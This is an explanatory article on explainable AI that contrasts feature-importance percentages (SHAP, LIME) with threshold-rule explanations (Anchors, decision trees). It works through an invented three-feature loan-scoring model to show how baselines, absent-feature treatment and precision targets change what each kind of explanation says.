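# Absolute versus relative explanations: why feature-importance percentages and threshold rules answer different questions

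## What are absolute and relative explanations?

Absolute and relative explanations are two ways of accounting for a single output of a computer model, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. A relative explanation gives how much each fact about the applicant contributed to the result compared with a reference point, often the average case, such as "income 42%, debt 33%". An absolute explanation gives ranges of values under which the result holds, such as "income at most 30,000 and debt at least 20,000". Both can be correct about the same decision, but they contain different information, and a reader who mistakes one for the other draws false conclusions.

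### Models, features and predictions

A model here is a procedure that takes facts about a case and returns a number or a category. Developers usually create one by fitting it to past cases with known outcomes, using a learning algorithm, rather than writing it by hand. Each input fact, such as an income, an age or a blood glucose reading, is called a feature. The output is called a prediction, even when it doesn't forecast anything, as when a model classifies a mushroom as poisonous. In lending, the prediction may be a score or the decision the lender reaches by comparing that score with a cut-off.

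Models that learn from data often combine their features in ways that nobody, including their developers, can follow. The research field of explainable AI tries to make up for this, largely with separate methods that probe a finished model and describe its behaviour in simpler terms. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, lists doctors, judges, drivers and bankers as people who need to spot a model's errors and decide how far to trust it. Two people may also want different things from the same prediction. Someone selling a house may look for ways to raise its value, while the estate agent may wonder why the model's estimate differs from the agent's own. An applicant whom a bank turns down may want to contest the decision or prepare a second application.

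Model builders do not always provide explanations that fit these needs. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale. But the decision-makers who receive the list want to know, among other things, how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention, which a ranking cannot show.

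Explanations can also be local, concerning one prediction, or global, concerning the model as a whole. Both contributions and value ranges can be given at either level. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanation requirements under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, used a credit example with a global chart of each feature's average contribution and a local chart for one applicant. The local chart starts from the average score for "good credit", 0.7, and the applicant's features lower it to 0.32. A companion chart shows the same refusal as a rise in the score for "bad credit", from 0.3 to 0.68.

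A rule's scope matters to a reader. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) extracts rules from models that combine many decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple tests. It compares a global rule with a local one that has the same outcome. Each has four conditions, including one on hours per week, but the thresholds for hours differ. According to the paper, there is no inherent reason for a global explanation to match a local one, and a local rule may predict wrongly for other cases that fit it. So a threshold in a bank's letter to a customer about one decision is not necessarily the bank's general policy.

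### A loan model with three features

The following model is invented, and small enough to check by hand. A lender scores each applicant on three features, with income and debt in thousands:

score = 2 × income − debt + 3 × years in job

The lender approves a loan at a score of 60 or more and refuses it below that. Applicant A has an income of 30, a debt of 20 and 2 years in the job. The applicant's score is 2 × 30 − 20 + 3 × 2 = 46, so the lender refuses the loan.

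Anyone who has the formula and the cut-off has a complete global explanation, since they can work out every applicant's result. Real lenders rarely hand out a formula, and for a complicated model it would help few applicants. A is more likely to receive a local explanation, of one kind or the other:

| | Relative explanation | Absolute explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What A reads | Income 42%, debt 33%, years in job 25% | Refused because income is at most 30, debt at least 20 and years in job at most 6 |
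| The question it answers | What moved this result away from the usual one? | Within what values does this result hold? |

Each percentage is a contribution share, the part of the gap between A's score and the baseline that the method attributes to one feature. The baseline in this example is an average applicant's score. All three features lowered A's score relative to that baseline, and income lowered it the most. The list does not include A's income, the average income or the cut-off of 60.

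The absolute explanation is a threshold rule, an if-then statement with cut-off values that implies a prediction. Every number in it is a value on a feature's own scale, in thousands or in years, rather than a comparison with the average applicant. The model refuses everyone who falls inside all three ranges. Two of the limits equal A's own income and debt. The third limit is 6 years in the job, and A has 2, so the refusal would stand even after four more years. The rule does not show whether income matters more than years in job.

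The two explanations also concern different outputs. The shares break down the score of 46, while the rule explains the decision. An applicant with an income of 20, a debt of 30 and 1 year in the job would score 13 but could still receive exactly the same rule as A.

### Two questions behind one "why"

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) treat an explanation as an answer to a question. They drew up a bank of questions that people might ask about a model and used it in interviews with 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM. They questioned whether a doctor would be satisfied with the most popular kind of answer, which lists what contributed to the model's output, such as sneezing and headache for a flu diagnosis.

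Their taxonomy pairs each form of explanation with the questions it can address. Local feature importance, a relative explanation, can address only "Why". Local rules can address both "Why" and "How to still be this", meaning which changes, often the largest ones, would leave the prediction the same. The second question is close to "within what values does this result hold?".

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) extends the scheme to particular methods. It lists the three most relevant here, SHAP, LIME and Anchors, under "Why", but only Anchors under "How to still be this". SHAP is a widely used family of methods and software for estimating Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over all orders in which the features could be added. LIME fits a simple weighted model around one case and reports its weights. Anchors searches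 for a short threshold rule that holds with high probability around one case.

People use "why" to ask for both kinds of explanation. When A asks why the lender refused, A may mean "why did I score lower than people usually do?", which the percentages answer, or "which facts about me were enough for a refusal?", which the rule answers. A's wording doesn't show which explanation A will get.

A may also want to know what would have led to approval. Liao and her co-authors list this as a separate question, "How to be that". The usual answer is a counterfactual explanation, which states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. A would have scored exactly 60 with an income of 37 and the same debt and years in the job, but neither of A's two explanations includes that income figure.

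### The definitions in symbols

For the relative kind the standard form is a sum:

prediction = baseline + contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + …

A feature attribution method gives each feature a number for its part in a prediction. Contribution shares are these numbers expressed as percentages of their total. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) states that explanations of this type indicate only positive or negative influence compared with a reference value.

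*Fiper* (2024), which presents a way of displaying rules and importance scores together, defines a rule, the absolute kind of explanation, as p → y, where y is the model's output and p is a list of conditions that must all hold. Each condition places a feature between a lower and an upper bound or, for a categorical feature, within a set of permitted categories. A rule covers a case that meets every condition. A's rule has the conditions income ≤ 30, debt ≥ 20 and years in job ≤ 6, with refusal as y.

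*Fiper* adds that importance scores rank the features explicitly, whereas the conditions in a rule do not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that split a prediction into a sum, classes Anchors as a boundary case because its output is a rule, with no number for any individual feature.

The definition covers only what happens while the values stay inside their ranges. *LionForests* (2019), which presents a method for producing value-range rules for random forests (models built from many decision trees), states that the system assigns the same class while the values stay within their ranges and that the prediction "may change" if one of them leaves its range. For A, the prediction often would not change. For example, an income of 31 breaks the rule and brings the score to 48, which the lender still refuses.

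Showing a value on a familiar scale does not make an explanation absolute in this sense either. *HepDecide*, a prototype that supports decisions about chronic liver disease, shows the five biomarkers that contribute most to a patient's risk estimate and flags each as above, within or below its clinical reference range. The contributions are a relative explanation. The flags compare the patient with a clinical norm, and a biomarker could return to normal without changing the model's prediction. Clinicians do want such context. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview-based evaluation with cardiovascular professionals, participants who were largely happy with SHAP charts still recommended reference lines for normal or threshold values. A line for the normal range would show them whether a reading is unusual, but not how far the reading could move before the model's output changed.

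### What the literature calls them

"Absolute" and "relative" are not established names for these two kinds of explanation. No paper appears to use the words in this sense, and searching for them turns up mostly unrelated results.

Researchers more often use the terms "weights" and "rules". *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), for example, studies how people reason with each. Another common pair is "feature attribution" and "rule-based explanation". *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) calls these the two broad strategies that practitioners use for tabular data, which fits in a spreadsheet with one column per feature.

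"Weights" is the looser of these terms because it can also mean the multipliers, or factors, inside a model, so readers have to check which quantity a paper or product means. The display that Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested is global, and it shows each feature's factor and the product of that factor and the feature's value. For the loan model, the factors are 2, −1 and 3, and the products for A are 60, −20 and 6. None of these numbers depends on an average applicant, and they are very different from the shares of 42%, 33% and 25%. Years in job has the largest factor in the formula but the smallest share in A's explanation.

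"Absolute" causes more confusion, because descriptions of SHAP often use it in its arithmetical sense, the size of a number without its sign. The documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* defines a feature's global importance as the mean absolute value of its SHAP values over a set of cases. Suppose income lowers one applicant's score by 12 points and raises another's by 12. The plain mean is zero, which would make income look irrelevant, but dropping the minus sign first gives a mean of 12. This is still an average distance from a baseline and contains no income threshold, so a "mean absolute SHAP value" is a relative explanation despite its name. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, a medical paper, uses both words in one sentence, where SHAP values shift a prediction "relative to the model baseline" and "aggregated absolute values" describe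 importance for the whole model. Both phrases refer to feature attribution.

"Relative" has more than one meaning too. In *Relative Feature Importance*, König, Molnar and colleagues (2020) measure how much a feature matters to a model's performance relative to a chosen set of other features, so they compare features and use no baseline applicant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) mentions methods that look for an "absolute/relative order of feature importance", where both adjectives describe a ranking.

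## What does a contribution percentage measure, and compared with what?

A's contribution percentages divide the gap between A's score and the average applicant's. To calculate them, the lender needs the average applicant's values: an income of 35, a debt of 12 and 4 years in the job. The model gives this applicant 2 × 35 − 12 + 3 × 4 = 70 points, 24 more than A.

### Contributions in a linear model

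The lender's model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In such a model, the standard formula for a contribution is

contribution = weight × (value − average value)

| Feature | Weight | A's value | Average value | Contribution to A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 30 | 35 | 2 × (30 − 35) = −10 |
| Debt | −1 | 20 | 12 | −1 × (20 − 12) = −8 |
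| Years in job | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 × (2 − 4) = −6 |
| Total | | | | −24 |

The contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline, 46 − 70 = −24. Lundberg and Lee (2017) call this property local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, and other authors call it efficiency or completeness. For linear models, Lundberg and Lee's paper mistakenly gives the model's constant term as the baseline. The loan model's constant is 0, and 0 − 24 does not equal the prediction of 46. The sum works only if the baseline is the average prediction, 70.

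Each contribution depends on the feature's weight in the model and how far the applicant's value is from the average. Debt has the smallest weight, but A's debt is 8 above average, so it contributes more than years in job. If the average income were 30 instead of 35, A's income would contribute nothing, although every extra thousand would still add 2 points.

### The Shapley value

Most models are not simple sums. The effect of a low income may depend on the applicant's debt, in which case income's contribution depends on whether debt has already entered the calculation. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game, handles this by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can enter.

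Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have A's values and all other features are "absent". For now, an absent feature takes the average applicant's value. The contribution of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, in the units of the output.
- n is the number of features, and the sum (Σ) runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, including the empty set.
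- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the output when feature i becomes present and the features in S are already there.
- The fraction is the weight of that change. There are n! possible orders of n features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

With three features, the weights are 1/3 when income enters first (A's income takes the score from 70 to 60), 1/6 when it enters after debt alone (62 to 52), 1/6 when it enters after years in job alone (64 to 54), and 1/3 when it enters last (56 to 46). The change is −10 each time because order doesn't matter in a linear model with a fixed reference case, so the weighted average is also −10.

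The shares change if the lender explains its decision instead of its score, even though the applicant, the model and the baseline stay the same. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average applicant has a 1. Replacing one of the average applicant's values with A's lowers the score to 60, 62 or 64, which is still an approval. Replacing two lowers it to 52, 54 or 56, which is a refusal. The feature replaced second therefore receives the whole change of −1. Each feature is second in two of the six possible orders, so each receives an average of −1/3, a share of 33%.

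The main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that express a prediction as a baseline plus one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The baseline and the numbers must add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A missing feature must receive zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, that feature's contribution must not fall (consistency).

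The theorem determines how to divide the gap once v is chosen, but not which v to choose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this choice also has consequences. Calling a set of percentages "the" Shapley values leaves the baseline, the treatment of absent features and the output unspecified.

Calculating the values exactly requires the model's output for every set of features. Three features form 8 sets, but 20 form more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

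### LIME's weights

LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), instead creates many altered copies of a case and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The fit balances accuracy near the case against simplicity, usually by limiting the number of features. LIME reports the linear model's coefficients. A feature can also count against the prediction, as the absence of fatigue does in the paper's example of a flu diagnosis.

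A weight's meaning depends on how the copies differ from the original. If LIME varied the raw income, debt and years and kept all three features, it would recover the loan model's weights of 2, −1 and 3 for every applicant. If each copy instead either kept A's value for each feature or replaced it with the average, the fitted weights would be −10, −8 and −6. For tabular data, LIME's software often prints a range of values beside each weight, but that range does not show where the prediction stays the same.

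The second set-up has the same form as SHAP, but the two generally give different numbers when the model is not a simple sum. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual rules for weighting the copies do not recover Shapley values, and that its contributions may then not add up to the prediction. They derived the weighting that recovers Shapley values and used it in Kernel SHAP, which estimates them for any model. This weighting is highest for copies in which very few or nearly all of the features are present.

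### The same refusal against a different baseline

The lender could also compare A with someone it only just approved. Suppose this applicant has an income of 31, a debt of 8 and 2 years in the job, which gives exactly 60 points. The same formula, with this applicant's values in place of the averages, gives a very different explanation:

| Feature | Against the average applicant (score 70) | Against a just-approved applicant (score 60) |
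|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 (42%) | −2 (14%) |
| Debt | −8 (33%) | −12 (86%) |
| Years in job | −6 (25%) | 0 (0%) |
| Total | −24 | −14 |

The main reason for A's result has changed from income to debt, although neither the model nor A has changed. Years in job now contributes nothing because both applicants have been in their jobs for 2 years, though another year would still add 3 points to A's score.

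Both columns are correct. The left explains why A scored lower than the average applicant, and the right explains why A scored lower than this approved applicant. If the lender explained the decision instead of the score, comparing A with the approved applicant would give income and debt 50% each, because either difference alone would have turned that approval into a refusal.

The choice of baseline also changes the contributions in models simpler than the loan model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If both features are 0 in the baseline, each receives half of the result. If the first is already 1 in the baseline and the second is 0, the second receives all of it.

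### What an "absent" feature is

A model that expects three inputs cannot usually run on two, so every Shapley method has to put something in the place of an absent feature. Using one fixed reference case, as above, is the simplest solution. The two main alternatives use many past cases:

- An interventional method fills in the absent features with values from past applicants, whatever A's other values are, and averages the resulting predictions.
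- A conditional method averages only over applicants who share A's values on the features that are present.

For the loan model, the interventional method gives the same answer as a comparison with the average applicant, because a linear model's average score equals its score for the average applicant. The conditional method can give a different answer. Suppose applicants with A's income of 30 have an average debt of 16, applicants with A's debt of 20 have an average income of 31, and years in job are unrelated to both. Knowing only A's income lowers the expected score from 70 to 56, because low income now also goes with higher debt. Knowing only A's debt lowers it from 70 to 54, and knowing both lowers it to 52.

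Income therefore accounts for −14 if it enters before debt and −2 if it enters after, an average of −8. Debt accounts for −16 if it enters before income and −4 if it enters after, an average of −10. Years in job stays at −6. The baseline is still 70 and the total still −24, but income's share of the total is now 33% and debt's is 42%.

A conditional method can give a contribution to a feature that the model ignores. If the lender recorded postcodes without using them, and people in A's postcode tended to have low incomes, knowing the postcode would lower A's expected score. An interventional method would give the postcode a contribution of zero. But interventional methods create combinations that rarely occur, such as a very low income with a debt that only high earners have, and the model's output for such a case may mean little.

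Researchers disagree about which problem is worse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who recommend the interventional approach for almost all uses because the conditional one confuses association with causation. It also cites Aas, Jullum and Løland, who recommend the conditional approach for risk management because the interventional one relies on unrealistic combinations. According to the survey, interventional values are suited to debugging a model, and conditional values to finding out how informative a feature is in the observed data.

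SHAP software also differs for practical reasons. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, but these are hard to estimate, so they proposed approximating them by treating the features as independent. *RelShap* (2026), which proposes a way to exclude impossible combinations of values, classes the default Kernel SHAP as interventional and notes that estimating the conditional distribution can also introduce errors. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced TreeExplainer, which calculates exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees. By default, it estimates conditional averages by following the branches of the trees, but it also has an option that assumes independence. Two analysts can therefore explain the same model with "SHAP" and get different percentages, with neither making a mistake.

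People who use the explanations may not notice a problem, because the way absence is represented, which most of them never see, can change how confident they feel without making them more accurate. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value that represent absence differently. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with an identical display for every version. No version made decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but the odds of a higher confidence rating were about 1.5 times as high with the conditional version, with a fixed baseline of average values and with a version that used counterfactual cases.

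### From contributions to percentages

Turning contributions into shares takes two steps. Drop the minus signs, then divide each size by the sum of the sizes:

share of feature i = |φᵢ| / (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φₙ|) × 100%

For A, the sizes are 10, 8 and 6, which add up to 24. Dividing each by 24 gives 42%, 33% and 25% after rounding. Comparing A with two more applicants, B and C, shows how much information this division removes. The baseline for all three is the same average applicant.

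| Applicant | Income, debt, years | Score and decision | Contributions | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 20, 2 | 46, refused | −10, −8, −6 | 42%, 33%, 25% |
| B | 40, 20, 2 | 66, approved | +10, −8, −6 | 42%, 33%, 25% |
| C | 32.5, 16, 3 | 58, refused | −5, −4, −3 | 42%, 33%, 25% |

A and B both receive 42% for income, even though A's income lowers the score and B's above-average income raises it. A and C also have identical shares, although A missed the cut-off by 14 points and C missed it by 2. The percentages leave out the direction of each contribution, the size of the total, and the baseline, so readers can misread them in several ways.

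Keeping the signs would not produce better percentages. B's contributions add up to only −4, because the good income nearly cancels out the other two. Dividing by that total would give −250% for income, 200% for debt and 150% for years in job. Dropping the signs avoids such figures, but B's shares then describe parts of all the movement up and down instead of parts of the gap between 66 and 70.

Percentages are also unreliable when a case is close to the baseline. An exactly average applicant has three contributions of zero, so calculating their shares would require dividing by zero. Estimated contributions are rarely exactly zero, so the calculation usually still produces percentages, which hides the problem. In *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, Kary Främling tested a linear model with four features on a case whose true Shapley values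 were all zero. The signs of the estimates changed at random between runs, and the averages over 50 runs were 0.004, −0.001, −0.001 and 0.001. Converted into shares, these averages would give the first feature 57% and the others 14% each, entirely because of sampling error.

In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) recommend keeping the units of the prediction when explaining regression models, which predict quantities such as prices or energies. A contribution of −10 points can be compared with the 14 points that A needed, but a contribution of 42% cannot. They also warn that any set of scores can be rescaled to reach the right total without making the individual scores accurate. Percentages have the same weakness, since they add up to 100 whichever method produced them.

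### Influence and importance

Many products label contribution shares "feature importance". Främling calls these shares "influence" and, following decision theory, reserves "importance" for how much changing a feature could change the result.

The example is a student's average grade, weighted by credits. A course's importance is its number of credits, since a course with more credits can move the average further. Its influence depends on a reference, such as the average grades of other students in the same year. The influence is positive if the student did better in the course than the other students' average, and negative if the student did worse. If the student's grade in the course with the most credits equals that average, the course has no influence, even though it is still the most important.

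For models in general, Främling measures importance with a quantity called contextual importance. It takes one case, varies a single feature across its possible values while the others stay fixed, and records how far the output moves. The result is

contextual importance = (highest output − lowest output when only this feature varies) / (highest − lowest output when all features vary)

Suppose the lender's applicants can have incomes from 15 to 65, debts from 0 to 40 and 0 to 20 years in the job. Income can then move the score by 100 points, debt by 40 and years in job by 60. Together they can move it by 200, so their importances are 50%, 20% and 30%. These figures are the same for every applicant because the model is linear. Years in job therefore has an importance of 30% for A, even though its influence was zero when A was compared with the just-approved applicant.

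A second quantity, contextual utility, measures where the applicant's value falls between the worst and best possible outcomes for that feature. A's values are 0.3 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0.1 for years in job. Unlike the influence percentages, the two quantities together show that income has the most room to raise the score (70 of its 100 points), followed by years in job (54 of its 60).

In the four-feature experiment, the case with no influences still had importances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which match the model's weights. Främling originated the contextual method, so the paper's preference for it comes from an interested party, but the distinction between influence and importance does not depend on that preference. Importance needs no baseline, but it does depend on a chosen range of values. If the lender considered incomes up to 115 instead of 65, income's importance would rise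 from 50% to 67%.

### Importance for the model as a whole

Influence and contextual importance can both describe a single case. Other measures, also called "feature importance", describe a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Permutation importance is one of the most common. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases, so that each applicant receives someone else's income, for example, and measures how much the model's errors increase. A large increase means that the model relied on the feature to predict correctly. Unlike a breakdown of A's score, this method requires the true outcomes, such as whether past borrowers repaid.

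The other common measure, the average size of the SHAP values, doesn't use the true outcomes, so it doesn't measure whether a feature makes the predictions more accurate. Suppose every applicant in the lender's records had been in the job for exactly 4 years. Shuffling the years would change nothing, and the average size of their SHAP values would be zero, but the formula would still add 3 points for each year the next applicant had been in the job.

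The measures can disagree considerably on real data. Främling compared them on a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Gender's share of the total importance was 24% under permutation importance and 48% under averaged SHAP values. For a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the share for capital gains was 10% under permutation importance, 14% under averaged SHAP values and 30% under averaged contextual importance. A sentence such as "capital gains account for 14% of the model" is therefore incomplete without the name of the measure.

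None of these averages explains an individual result. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, trained their own model on the same income data. Capital gains had the third-highest average SHAP contribution, 0.73, but was among the three largest contributions for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week averaged 0.43 but was in the top three for 34%. A few people with very large capital gains had pulled that feature's average up.

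Conversely, in a mortality model built on data from 14,407 people, Lundberg and colleagues found that features with low overall importance could matter enormously for specific individuals, for instance when a medical test result was far out of range. A lender would be wrong to use A's own breakdown to tell A that "income accounts for 42% of our decisions", or to send every applicant its overall ranking as a personal explanation.

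### Letting the user choose the reference value

Someone has to choose the reference value that contributions are measured against, and software packages often default to zero or the average. Letzgus and colleagues propose that the reference value should be part of the user's question. For example, a buyer may want to know why an item costs 1,200 dollars instead of its usual 1,000. An explanation of the whole 1,200 dollars would mostly cover factors that never change.

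They illustrate the point with an auction in which one bidder offers 1,100, another offers 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. Against a reference of zero, the bidders' Shapley values are 650 and 450, a roughly equal split, because either bidder alone would have brought in most of the money. But if the seller would not have accepted less than 1,000 and wants to know where the extra 100 came from, the first bidder receives all of the credit and the second none.

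A reference value close to the prediction can also make an explanation more specific. The same paper explains a neural network that estimates people's ages from photographs. When the researchers asked why it judged a 96-year-old to be older than 10, nearly every part of the face contributed. When they asked why the estimate was higher than 80, the contributions came mainly from the area around the eyes.

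The wording of A's question suggests whether to compare A's score with the average of 70 ("Why is my score lower than usual?") or with the cut-off of 60 ("Why did you refuse me?"). If the lender states which reference it used, A can see which question the percentages answer.

The percentages depend on the reference applicant as well as the reference score, because many different applicants have the same score. The just-approved applicant above scored 60, but so would someone who differed from A in only one feature, with an income of 37, a debt of 6, or 6 years and 8 months in the job. Compared with that person, the feature that differed would have a share of 100%.

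Using a single reference case can bias the explanation, while averaging over many cases reduces the bias but takes more computing time. Rescaling an existing explanation to the new total takes little computation, but it would leave A's shares at 42%, 33% and 25% whatever the reference. Letzgus and colleagues, who discuss this problem in general terms, instead restructure the last layers of a neural network around the chosen value, without changing its predictions. On five small datasets, this reduced the error, measured against Shapley values for the new reference, by more than 22% compared with rescaling. The technique works only for networks whose final layers have a suitable form.

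A well-chosen comparison may also be harder to understand. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested a version that draws its comparison cases only from those with a specified model output, much as a lender might compare A only with approved applicants. Of the versions tested, it did best on their measure of how much explanations differ between cases on opposite sides of a decision boundary, but participants consistently rated it as confusing.

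## What does a threshold rule guarantee?

A's contribution shares change with the reference applicant, so nobody can check them without knowing which reference the lender used. Anyone with the formula and the cut-off can prove, without a reference, that meeting A's threshold rule (income at most 30, debt at least 20 and years in job at most 6) always leads to a refusal.

### Proving A's rule

The score rises with income and years in job, and falls with debt. Among all the applicants who meet the three conditions, the highest scorer therefore has the most income, the least debt and the most years that the rule allows:

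2 × 30 − 20 + 3 × 6 = 58

The lender approves loans from 60 points, so it refuses everyone the rule covers, including people who have not applied yet.

This proof does not use the average applicant, so the rule would stay true if the average changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that every additive attribution method requires a reference point. A's rule is absolute in the sense that it requires only the model and the cut-off.

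A threshold rule guarantees the decision but not the score. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the same limitation in exception-free explanations of machine-learning models, which guarantee the predicted class but not the model's confidence.

### Other rules that are equally valid

A is 14 points short of approval, and a rule can use this gap in different ways. If the rule's limits start at A's own values, raising the income limit by 1 uses 2 points, lowering the debt limit by 1 uses 1, and raising the years limit by 1 uses 3. The rule has no exceptions as long as the total stays below 14.

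| Rule for refusal | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Income at most 30, debt at least 20, years at most 6 | 60 − 20 + 18 = 58 |
| Income at most 30, debt at least 7, years at most 2 | 60 − 7 + 6 = 59 |
| Income at most 36, debt at least 20, years at most 2 | 72 − 20 + 6 = 58 |

All three rules are true, and A meets all of them, but they cover different people. Someone with an income of 25, a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job meets only the middle rule. Nothing in the model makes any one of them the definitive rule for A, so the person or software producing the explanation has to choose.

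The limits in a rule must also be used together. Combining the loosest limit from each rule gives an income of at most 36, at most 6 years and a debt of at least 7, which allows scores up to 83.

A rule's limits can be loosened less when the case is close to the cut-off. Applicant C from the previous section scored 58, so C's rule can only allow changes that move the score by less than 2 points. For example, C's income limit could rise from 32.5 to 33, but not to 34.

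### Rules from a decision tree

A decision tree produces rules without any extra work. A case starts at the top of the tree and follows the branch that matches the result of each test until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, which holds the prediction. The tests along the path form a threshold rule.

Suppose a lender uses a decision tree that tests whether income is at most 30, then whether debt is at least 20, then whether years in job are at most 6, and refuses the loan if all three conditions hold. A's path is then exactly the first rule in the table. The rule has no exceptions, because every applicant with the same test results ends up at the same leaf. But it may include unnecessary conditions. If both outcomes of the last test led to a refusal, the path would still include years in job, although it would make no difference.

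Many accurate models combine many trees, so no single path determines the prediction. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, studied models with 50 trees for each possible outcome. A case follows one path through every tree, and the leaf it reaches adds a number to the total for that tree's outcome. The model predicts the outcome with the largest total.

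An analyst could train one small tree to imitate such a model, but the tree's rules would be guaranteed only for the tree. Suppose the lender's tree imitates the loan formula and approves applicants who answer yes, yes and no. It would approve someone with an income of 20, a debt of 30 and 7 years in the job, but the formula gives that person a score of 31 and refuses the loan. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, argue that simple imitations cannot fully capture complex models and so lead users to wrong conclusions. They instead look for a rule that applies around a single case.

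### How Anchors searches for a rule

Anchors needs only the model's predictions, so it works for models whose internal structure is unknown or too complicated to analyse. For tabular data, the search has five steps:

1. **Cut the features into bins.** Each numerical feature becomes a small number of ranges. Alibi's *Anchors*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, describes cutting at quantiles, which put roughly equal numbers of past cases into each bin.
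2. **Propose conditions.** The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and tries adding each condition that the case meets. For A, these might be "income at most 30", "debt at least 20" and "years at most 6".
3. **Sample altered cases.** For each candidate rule, the software creates cases that meet the rule's conditions and takes their other values from past cases.
4. **Estimate precision.** The software asks the model for a prediction on each altered case and calculates how often it matches the original one. To save time, it concentrates on the candidate with the best estimate and its strongest rival, and stops once it can separate them with enough confidence.
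5. **Extend and choose.** The search keeps the most precise candidates, ten in the original experiments, and tries adding another condition to each. Among the rules it finds that reach the precision target, it returns the one with the widest coverage.

The precision of a rule R is the probability that the model makes the same prediction for an altered case that meets R as for the original case. Its coverage is the probability that an altered case meets R at all. Anchors looks for the rule with the highest coverage that satisfies

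P(precision(R) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

- τ (tau) is the precision target.
- δ (delta) is the accepted risk that the rule misses the target, since the search only estimates precision from samples.

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05, so the search must establish with at least 95% confidence (1 − δ) that at least 95% (τ) of the altered cases covered by the rule get the same prediction.

The sampling takes most of the running time. The original experiments took a few seconds to a few minutes per explanation, but *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that one explanation can take several hours in some settings. Its version reuses partial rules from earlier cases, which made it 8.74 times as fast at explaining a language model with 8 billion parameters.

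### Precision and coverage in the loan example

Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 past applicants. Counting them directly, instead of sampling altered cases, gives these invented figures for the rules that Anchors could build for A:

| Conditions | Applicants covered | Of those, refused | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 510 | 51% | 100% |
| Income at most 30 | 400 | 320 | 80% | 40% |
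| Debt at least 20 | 300 | 255 | 85% | 30% |
| Years at most 6 | 800 | 440 | 55% | 80% |
| Income at most 30, years at most 6 | 320 | 272 | 85% | 32% |
| Debt at least 20, years at most 6 | 240 | 212 | 88% | 24% |
| Income at most 30, debt at least 20 | 200 | 190 | 95% | 20% |
| All three | 160 | 160 | 100% | 16% |

The rule "income at most 30 and debt at least 20" covers 200 of the 1,000 applicants, a coverage of 20%. The lender refused 190 of those 200, a precision of 95%. The ten exceptions must have been in their jobs for at least 6 years and 8 months, since nobody else who meets both conditions can reach 60 points. Adding the condition on years removes these exceptions, but it also removes 30 people whom the shorter rule described correctly.

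The precision target determines which of these rules A receives. With enough samples, a target of 75% would produce "income at most 30" alone, a target of 90% would add the condition on debt, and a target of 99% would require all three conditions. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) varied the target on six datasets and found that higher targets produced more distinct rules.

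An estimate of exactly 95% would not satisfy a 95% target, because of the confidence requirement. If the 200 applicants were a random sample, the rule's true precision could plausibly be between about 91% and 97%. Anchors would therefore test more altered cases before accepting the rule.

Ribeiro and colleagues measured both quantities on new cases from three tabular datasets, with three types of model for each. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, but average coverage was only between 1.1% and 28.6%. A typical rule therefore held for nearly everyone it covered, but left most people out. For a model that predicts whether a loan will go bad, one rule had a single condition, a credit score of at most 649. Another rule, for a case with a middling credit score, also included the size of the loan.

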